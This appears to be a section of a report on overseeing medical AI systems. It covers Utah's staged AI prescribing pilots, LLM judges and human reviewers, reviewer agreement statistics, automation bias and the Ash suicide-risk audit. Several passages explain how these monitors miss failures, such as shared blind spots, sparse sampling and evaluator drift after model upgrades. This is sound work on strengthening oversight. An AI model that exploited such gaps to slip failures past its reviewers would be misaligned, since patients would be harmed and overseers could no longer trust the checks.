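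Utah has written staged reductions into agreements with several companies. The state's Office of AI Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, and it must refuse or refer certain patients, including children and anyone who is pregnant.

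Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third, physicians read only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician. Accounts differ on how often the sample is drawn. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes weekly samples, but *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) reports a monthly sample of 10%. The state's own *Frequently Asked Questions* (Utah Office of AI Policy) also describes a monthly sample, of at least 10%.

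The Utah Office of AI Policy has made similar agreements with Doctronic and with Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. The office has published a comparison that includes the thresholds for Legion.

| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
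| Physicians review a sample | 10% a month | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | 95% | No figure in the draft agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% |

### What should allow a step down

Agreement with physicians is a weak test by itself when most requests are acceptable. If physicians would refuse 4% of requests, a system that approved every one would still meet Nolla's 95% target. Utah reduces this danger by also requiring no serious adverse events, no cases in which the system prescribed despite a rule that should have stopped it, and written state approval for each step.

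The 95% target is also undemanding, since Nolla said before the pilot that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Seeing no serious events in 100 patients would be only limited reassurance, because the true rate could still be about 3%. For mild acne creams, that may be enough evidence to move to a stage in which physicians still review every case, but it would be much too little for drugs that can kill.

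Doctronic's early results depend on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. This second review could only raise the figure, because it excluded cases the first physician had approved. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold. Nolla's first stage is stricter because, according to ABC News, two physicians must each approve a prescription.

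The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its suspension in April 2026. Doctronic had planned to advance after 250 patients, but seven months into the partnership physicians were still approving every renewal, so the reduction in physician review did not follow automatically from the number of cases.

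The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic graded the disagreements between its system and its physicians by how much harm they could have done. Doctronic placed none above "minor-to-moderate risk". A regulator can learn more from these grades than from a single percentage, since 20 disagreements about paperwork matter less than one about a dangerous dose.

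Doctronic plans to have a judge review every patient interaction, and will depend on that judge more as physicians read less. But the benchmarks in the draft agreement, such as approval rates and agreement with physicians, do not include the judge's recall, so they do not show whether the remaining checks will work then.

A company can measure that recall while its staff still read everything. It applies the planned flags and sampling rules to conversations they have already read and counts the failures those rules would have left unread. Flo ran this kind of test when it compared the Critic with its clinicians, as did Included Health when it counted missed high-risk cases.

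After a step down, sampling is much less sensitive to rare failures. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 500 of them is wrong, and physicians read a random 10%. They would see a wrong prescription about once every five months. If a fault raised the error rate to 5%, they would expect to see about five in the next month's sample. Physicians can detect a large deterioration fairly quickly this way, but by then the system would have issued about 50 wrong prescriptions.

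### What should bring full reading back

Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. Any of these returns the system to full physician review, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The triggers are all problems that have already occurred. They don't include a new version of the underlying language model, which could make much of the earlier evidence obsolete.

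The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to approve in writing any changes to the proposal in which Nolla sets out its methods and safety protocols. Whether a model update needs approval would depend on how precisely the proposal describes the model.

Evidence about one part of a system may be of little use in judging another, as Utah has already accepted. The state originally allowed Doctronic to leave the first stage after 250 cases in total. It now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications, so a good record with blood-pressure drugs no longer counts towards antidepressants. The same reasoning applies to a change of model, since the new one may fail on cases that the old one handled well.

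The upgrade that made one of MagicSchool's evaluators much stricter was impossible to overlook. An upgrade that made an evaluator more lenient would produce fewer flags, which the company might mistake for an improvement. The colonoscopy study suggested that even an unchanged evaluator can become less useful when the chatbot improves.

Going back to reading every conversation after each small edit would be impractical for a company that changes its prompts often. Grow tests each new prompt on simulated conversations, then releases it alongside the current version and compares the two on automated scores and clients' outcomes. Clinicians could also read a fixed number of real conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them. A company has a stronger reason to return to reading everything when it introduces a new model, a new group of users or a new class of drugs,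 until it has repeated the measurements that justified reading less.

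## How reliable the human reviewers are

Most of the recall figures in the earlier sections treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so reviewers' mistakes can make a good evaluator's recall look low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies contain a failure. Reviewers catch 70 of them but also wrongly mark 99 of the acceptable replies, or 1%. An evaluator that made no mistakes would flag only 70 of the 169 replies that the reviewers marked, so the company would calculate its recall as 41%. If an evaluator missed the same 30 failures as the reviewers, its recall would be overstated, because the calculation would leave those failures out.

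Researchers usually check reviewers by having several people read the same outputs and measuring how much they agree. Low agreement is a warning that at least some of them are wrong or applying different standards, but high agreement doesn't show that they are right, since they can all make the same mistake.

### What agreement statistics measure

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. For example, two reviewers might read the same 1,000 conversations and each mark 20 as failures.

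| | Second reviewer: failure | Second reviewer: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: failure | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| First reviewer: acceptable | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 970 of the 1,000 conversations, or 97%. But of the 35 conversations that at least one reviewer marked as failures, both marked only five. Two people who each marked 20 conversations as failures at random would still agree on about 96% of the conversations, because both would call nearly everything acceptable.

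Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using the same formula that Goel and colleagues used to compare models. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. For these reviewers, observed agreement is 0.97 and chance agreement is 0.9608, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. If each reviewer had marked half of the conversations as failures and they had still agreed on 97%, kappa would be 0.94.

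Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, and it can count a disagreement between "good" and "harmful" as more serious than one between neighbouring grades. A common rule is to distrust conclusions based on ratings with an alpha below 0.67. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the reviewers. Under one widely used guide, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

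These statistics depend on the outputs as well as the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of failures and pass 99% of acceptable conversations, and their errors are unrelated. Their kappa would be 0.83 if 20% of the conversations contained a failure, but only 0.14 if 0.2% did, because most of the failures they flagged would then be false alarms that the other reviewer didn't raise. A low kappa on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. A company learns more by measuring agreement on a sample that contains plenty of failures.

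### Psychiatrists with different standards

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which described problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and eating disorders. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples. Each then rated every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it, on eight five-point scales that included empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

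The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, all in the "poor" range. With the scales pooled, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies.

The psychiatrists disagreed in a consistent direction, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the cause. The widest gap was on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4.

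In interviews afterwards, C said a reply earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. The third psychiatrist, B, cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. Jafari and colleagues consider all of these legitimate clinical principles and think more training would not reconcile them.

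The interviews are strong evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed deeply about boundaries, but the low ICCs don't necessarily mean that they disagreed deeply on the other scales. Their average scores across all scales were between 3.6 and 4.2, and the typical deviation was about half a point. When most replies are of similar quality, even small differences between reviewers produce a low ICC. Jafari and colleagues are also inconsistent about the harm scales. They describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 was the best score, C was the most lenient of the three about harm, which would undermine their account of C as uniformly strict.

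The experts disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, and least on replies about attention deficit disorder, at 0.46. The difference is modest, but mistakes about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts are among the most dangerous.

Adding reviewers makes the average score steadier. If the pooled ICC of 0.27 held for other psychiatrists, it would take nine of them for the average to reach the "excellent" threshold of 0.75, and 32 on the boundaries scale. But averaging A's score of 4 and C's score of 2 gives a 3, which neither of them would defend. However many ratings a company collects, it still has to decide whether its chatbot must remind users that it is an AI.

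### Comparing judges with groups of clinicians

Clinicians agreed more closely when they had more specific criteria. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in conversations with a language model that played a teenager. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the conversations, with three working independently on each. They used 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal intent after recent self-harm, and marked each one as met, partly met, missed or not applicable. They saw the automated judge's result only after recording their own verdict, and then said whether the judge was right.

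Three clinicians rated 658 pairs of a conversation and a criterion. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.55, below the usual threshold for reliability, and in 46 pairs all three gave different answers. They had trouble distinguishing partial failures from complete ones. They also disagreed about how actively a chatbot should ask about risk, since its questions might introduce worries that the teenager had not raised. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in values and training, but they base this partly on Jafari's study.

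The chosen judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the 612 pairs that had a majority. Its alpha was only 0.63, because most criteria did not apply to most conversations. The judge and the majority both graded the chatbot's response in just 58 pairs, so at least 499 of the roughly 557 matches were agreement that a criterion did not apply. On those 58 pairs, alpha was 0.66.

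The highest agreement comes from a test of VERA-MH, a method for checking how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations on five qualities, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The three were unanimous on 336 of the 450 ratings. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

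| Conversations rated | Clinicians | Alpha among clinicians | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 single replies about mental health | 3 | 0.15 | No judge tested |
| 30 conversations with a simulated teenager | 10 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 90 conversations with simulated users, most at risk of suicide | 6 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the method, and they used a form with 30 specific items. The form also had rules for some questions on which clinicians might differ. Under one rule, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C could agree by following that rule, even if neither thought it was right.

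In both studies, the judge agreed with the clinicians' majority more than the clinicians agreed with one another. That doesn't make the judge more reliable than a clinician. Suppose each clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time. But the majority of three will be right 97% of the time, so a fourth, equally accurate clinician would agree with it 88% of the time. Bentley and colleagues also made the fairer comparison by treating the judge as one more reviewer. Alpha was then 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

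High agreement also does not guarantee high recall. The clinicians' majority found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught between 77% and 85% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the majority but the lowest recall, while GPT-5.2 had the highest recall. A company that chose its judge by agreement alone would have picked the one that missed the most, although the gap between the two was only eight ratings and could be chance.

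The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts can also change how much better one automated tool looks than another. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians assessed facts that two automated systems had identified as missing from hospital summaries, 250 candidates from each system. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the candidates from the new system and 83 from a pipeline that used a language model as judge, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Both clinicians confirmed 71 and 17 respectively, a ratio of more than 4 to 1.

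### Rare failures and long watches

Reviewers can also miss failures they would recognise if they were paying full attention. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described experiments prompted by radar operators who missed signals during the war. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and about a quarter or more after that.

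People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity makes people less willing to report a target, although they can still distinguish targets from other objects just as well.

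Neither experiment involved reading, and clinicians who read conversations can set their own pace. But Flo's trial was similar in that clinicians read thousands of answers, of which about 1% were inaccurate. If they missed 30% of the inaccurate answers, the true number would be about 67 instead of the 47 they found. Grow Therapy cited lapses of this kind as a reason not to have people read everything.

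Fox and colleagues cite two studies of clinical text that suggest reviewers miss a lot. In Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians found 50.4% of omissions when they had the source document beside them. In Shen and colleagues (2026), 12 radiologists looked for missing words in reports and found 62% on average, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%, so the choice of reviewer can matter a great deal.

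*One note in three* (2026), a study of software that drafts doctors' notes, cites a company's experiment in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The company stands to gain from that result, and some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may have been false alarms.

Human review can still remove many errors. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to notice, however, because they tend to appear in fluent sentences, while speech recognition often leaves garbled words.

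Triage may help reviewers stay alert. In the earlier example, about 15% of flagged conversations contained a failure, compared with 0.02% of unflagged ones. Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers are more likely to miss a failure in a random audit than in the flagged queue, even though the audit is meant to find failures the evaluator missed.

### Deferring to an automated verdict

A reviewer who sees an automated verdict may accept it without checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

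| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping them, so comparisons with unaided reading are more informative. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which incorrect computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified without help. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Deference may therefore depend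 less on trust in machines than on seeing someone else's answer first.

Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

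Physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Averages over all six cases may understate the effect of a bad recommendation, since half of the cases didn't have one and some physicians didn't consult ChatGPT.

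Some evidence suggests that deference is weaker in real care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before a consultation. The researchers could not distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians who had received no assessment. This counts against wholesale copying, but because the comparison covered the notes as a group, it doesn't show whether physicians noticed when a particular assessment was wrong.

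None of these experiments involved people reviewing stored conversations with a judge's verdict attached. Physicians in the Utah pilots, who approve prescriptions that the system has already recommended, do something closer to the experimental task. They may agree with the system so often partly because they defer to it. The state could test this by having some physicians decide before they see the recommendation.

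### What reduces these errors

The simplest way to keep reviewers from deferring to the automated verdict is to hide it until they have recorded their own, as Mock and colleagues did. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from the harm that wrong advice does when people see it first. The verdict is also harder to hide when reviewers read only flagged conversations, since they know that every one was flagged. A company could mix flagged and unflagged conversations in one queue and remove the labels. If the 1,178 flagged conversations in the earlier example made up half of such a queue, about 8% of the conversations in it would contain a failure, which is still common enough to keep reviewers alert.

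When people have to see the machine's answer, a second automated opinion may make them more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, the same proportion as in the 2025 trial. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the traffic light's own effect is unknown. And because models often share errors, some wrong recommendations would get a green light, which could make physicians less careful than having no light.

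Having two people read each conversation helps in the same way as using two evaluators. If each misses 30% of failures and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 20%. Many studies, including the Mayo Clinic's, ask a third person to settle disagreements, but that person doesn't examine failures that both readers missed. This step removes false alarms, but it can also discard a real failure that only one reader noticed. If the third reader also misses 30% and doesn't see the others' reasons, the three together miss about 22% of failures even when their errors are unrelated. A third reader who sees the reasons would probably do better, but might defer to the more persuasive colleague.

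A company can measure a reviewer's recall with planted test cases because it knows where the failures are. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and had two of four radiologists read each report. The radiologists rarely objected to reports without planted errors, recording three errors in 32 readings. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they recorded 4.2 on average, so they must have missed some. They also judged 71% of the invented findings to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to matter. A company should therefore have its own experts confirm that a planted failure is a real failure before it penalizes a reviewer for passing it.

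Planted cases can also counteract the effect of rarity. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, kept people more willing to report targets during later periods when targets were rare. This is likely to cause more false alarms too. A small set of planted cases gives only a rough measure of a reviewer's recall. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true recall from about 68% to 99%. Natural failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

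Calibration sessions, in which reviewers rate the same examples and discuss their differences, probably help when the instructions are unclear. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reported that pairs of clinicians in an early pilot of VERA-MH gave different ratings 57% of the time, and blamed limited training and an unclear rubric. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, after training and calibration, pairs differed only 17% of the time. The company had also rewritten the rubric and used a smaller group of clinicians, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sessions. During that study, the researchers recalculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback. Alpha barely changed, from 0.81 for the first set to 0.77 for all three sets combined.

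The psychiatrists in Jafari's study also had a calibration session but still disagreed about a chatbot's responsibilities to its users. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer discussion might only teach reviewers to conform. They recommend asking reviewers to state their clinical principles before rating and keeping each reviewer's ratings separate. A company that does this can see whether a disputed reply needs a closer reading or a policy decision.

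## Estimating the failures that nobody flagged

A company that cannot read every conversation can estimate how many failures its evaluators missed by comparing two evaluators or having people read a random sample. Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental-health support, did both in an audit of 20,000 real conversations. Caitlin Stamatis and colleagues describe the audit in *Beyond Simulations*.

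### The Ash audit

When a user of Ash may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot can recognise the danger and give the number of a crisis line. A separate classifier also reads the user's messages, but not the chatbot's replies, and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The researchers wanted to find risks that the classifier had missed and to check whether the chatbot had responded anyway.

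The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, and ran a judge four times on each conversation. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of the four runs. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required at least three flags.

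| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The psychologists confirmed 80 risk conversations that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the chatbot had given crisis resources. The two systems sometimes fail on different conversations. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and later wrote only in that code. The classifier did not flag these messages, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

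The three remaining conversations involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" near the end. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed the user without mentioning any resources.

Stamatis and colleagues divide these three failures by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, which gives 0.38%, but many of those conversations contained no risk. The classifier missed 80 people who were at risk, and three of them (3.75%) received no crisis resources. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

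### What 600 random conversations can show

The comparison could not reveal risks that both the judge and the classifier missed. To look for these, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what either system had found. Six contained a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five of the conversations that contained no risk.

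The judge caught all six risks in the sample, so its measured recall was 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that caught only 54% of risks would still catch all six about one time in 40. The specificity estimate of 99.2% is much more precise, with an interval from 98.1% to 99.7%, because the sample contained 594 conversations without a risk.

No one at risk in the sample went without crisis resources. From this, the researchers conclude that such failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is loose, because only about 1% of the conversations contained a risk. At that failure rate, about half of the people at risk would have received nothing. That would be 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, compared with the three that the audit found.

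The true number of failures is probably much closer to three, because the judge caught every risk in the sample. The researchers also estimate it by dividing the three known failures by the judge's recall, which gives three if recall was 100% and about 5.5 if it was 54%. But this assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a conversation the chatbot mishandled as any other. The judge, the classifier and the chatbot may all miss a user who hints at self-harm very indirectly, so the true number could be higher than 5.5.

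The article does not report the classifier's recall, but the sample allows a rough estimate. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations contained a risk, there were about 200 such conversations, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. The sample is also compatible with about 430 risk conversations, in which case the classifier missed at least 19%. In both cases, Ash's users depended heavily on the chatbot's own responses.

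All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the product. The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't show how Ash handles delusions, mania or eating disorders. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research.

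### The rule of three

The 0.5% limit comes from a calculation that statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a team reads n randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the team finds no failures in 600 conversations, the limit is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. The limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n if the team finds one failure and about 6.3 ÷ n if it finds two.

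Reviewers must read many answers to show that a failure rate is below a very low limit. To show that Flo's chatbot met the company's 0.02% limit on answers that risk major harm, clinicians would have to read 15,000 answers without finding any that do, about three times as many as they read in the trial.

The rule assumes that readers recognise every failure in the conversations they read. If they catch only 70%, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.7 × n), which is 0.71% for 600 conversations. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten conversations with the same user may all go wrong for the same reason, so a company learns less from them than from ten conversations with different users.

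A company can put a lower limit on recall by applying the rule to the conversations its evaluator did not flag. In the earlier example, reviewers find 180 failures among the flagged conversations, and another 20 are among the 98,822 unflagged ones. The table shows what the company could conclude if it read a sample of unflagged conversations and found no failures. The last column gives the chance that a sample of that size would contain none of the 20.

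| Unflagged conversations read | Upper limit on missed failures | Lower limit on recall | Chance of finding no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 494 | 27% | 89% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 65% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 86% | 12% |

If the company read 600 unflagged conversations, it would probably find no failures, but it could not rule out that its evaluator misses nearly three-quarters of all failures. Finding none in 10,000 would support a much stronger conclusion, but a sample that large would usually contain some.

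### What Flo's weekly sample would have found

McGee and colleagues planned a weekly random audit of at least 5% of dialogues, capped at 50. At the failure rates in the trial, a weekly sample of 50 would produce the following results.

| Kind of answer | Found in 5,195 dialogues | Expected in a sample of 50 | Average wait to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically inaccurate | 47 | 0.45 | 2 weeks |
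| Unsafe, at any level of severity | 13 | 0.13 | 8 weeks |
| Potentially significant harm | 2 | 0.02 | 1 year |

The sample would thus reveal little about unsafe answers. It would be more useful for detecting a sudden deterioration. Suppose Flo investigated whenever the sample contained three or more inaccurate answers. At the trial's rate of inaccurate answers, this would happen by chance in about one week in 90. If inaccurate answers became ten times as common, Flo would investigate in more than 80% of weeks. If they only doubled, it would investigate in about 6% of weeks and take about four months on average to notice the change.

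The cap takes effect once the service has more than 1,000 dialogues a week. As traffic grows beyond that, the sample becomes a smaller share of it but loses little precision. A random sample of 50 dialogues from a million estimates the failure rate almost as precisely as 50 from 5,000. However, the same undetected failure rate affects more people as traffic grows.

### Correcting a flag rate for known errors

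Companies can count flags on all of their traffic, so they might hope to calculate the failure rate from the flags. The share of conversations that an evaluator flags is

flag rate = recall × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

Solving this for the failure rate gives a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

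In the example, the evaluator flags 1,178 of 100,000 conversations. With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the formula gives (0.01178 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.2%, or 200 failures, which is the true number. The next table shows what the formula gives when the company's values for the evaluator's error rates are slightly wrong.

| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
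|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 200 |
| 80% | 99.0% | 225 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 312 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 88 |
| 90% | 98.8% | −25 |

An error of ten percentage points in recall has little effect on the estimate, but an error of a tenth of a point in specificity can more than halve it. This is because about 1,000 of the 1,178 flags are false alarms, and a tenth of a point adds or removes 100 of them.

In the Ash audit, for example, the judge flagged 2.24% of conversations in December in at least three of its four runs. With the specificity that clinicians measured on the random sample and a recall of 100%, the formula implies that 1.4% of conversations contained a risk. This estimate ranges from 0.35% to 1.9% across the interval for specificity.

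Clinicians would have to read about 38,000 acceptable conversations to estimate specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of that size would also include about 76 failures, and clinicians could estimate the failure rate from the sample alone with a margin of error of about 45 per 100,000. The corrected flag rate would have a margin of more than 110 per 100,000, so the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the evaluator.

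*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when the correction is better than counting the failures people find. The comparison assumes that the judge can label unlimited traffic and that people label the same number of outputs either way. When half of the outputs are failures, the paper's formula favours the correction if the judge's recall and specificity both exceed about 85%. At a failure rate of 0.2%, both would have to exceed about 99.8%.

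Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, as they should, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

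The correction can still be used when failures become more or less common, because it needs only the evaluator's recall and specificity. A company can measure these on a collection that contains extra failures and apply them to ordinary traffic, but only if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on both.

Those rates can change with the model under evaluation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions and measured each judge's recall + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one comparison led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

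A company that upgrades its chatbot could make the same mistake. Suppose the new version still causes 200 failures per 100,000, but its writing style lowers the evaluator's specificity from 99% to 98.9%. If the company kept using the old specificity, it would conclude that failures had risen from 200 to 312 per 100,000.

### Using the overlap between two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking those they catch, returning them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the number of failures when two reviewers read the same conversations separately.

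Suppose one reviewer finds 60 failures and another finds 50, with 40 in common. Together they have found 70. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If that reviewer is equally good at finding the failures that the first one missed, then 50 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is 75:

total failures = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75.

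Neither reviewer found the remaining five. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere between 70 and about 81.

A larger error arises if both reviewers overlook the same kind of failure. If there were really 100 failures, and the 30 that neither reviewer found were mostly omitted warnings, which both tend not to notice, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 40. The correlation between the reviewers' misses would be 0.41, close to the average that Kohli measured among language-model judges. Two judges that tend to miss the same failures would therefore be a poor choice for this method, and the estimate of 75 is better understood as a minimum.

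False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If ten of the conversations that only the first reviewer marked were acceptable, the estimated total would fall to 50 × 50 ÷ 40, or about 63. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before the company applies the formula.

The published results of the Ash audit are not enough for this calculation. The psychologists confirmed risks only in conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier did not. The formula also requires the number of real risks that both systems detected and the number that only the classifier detected.

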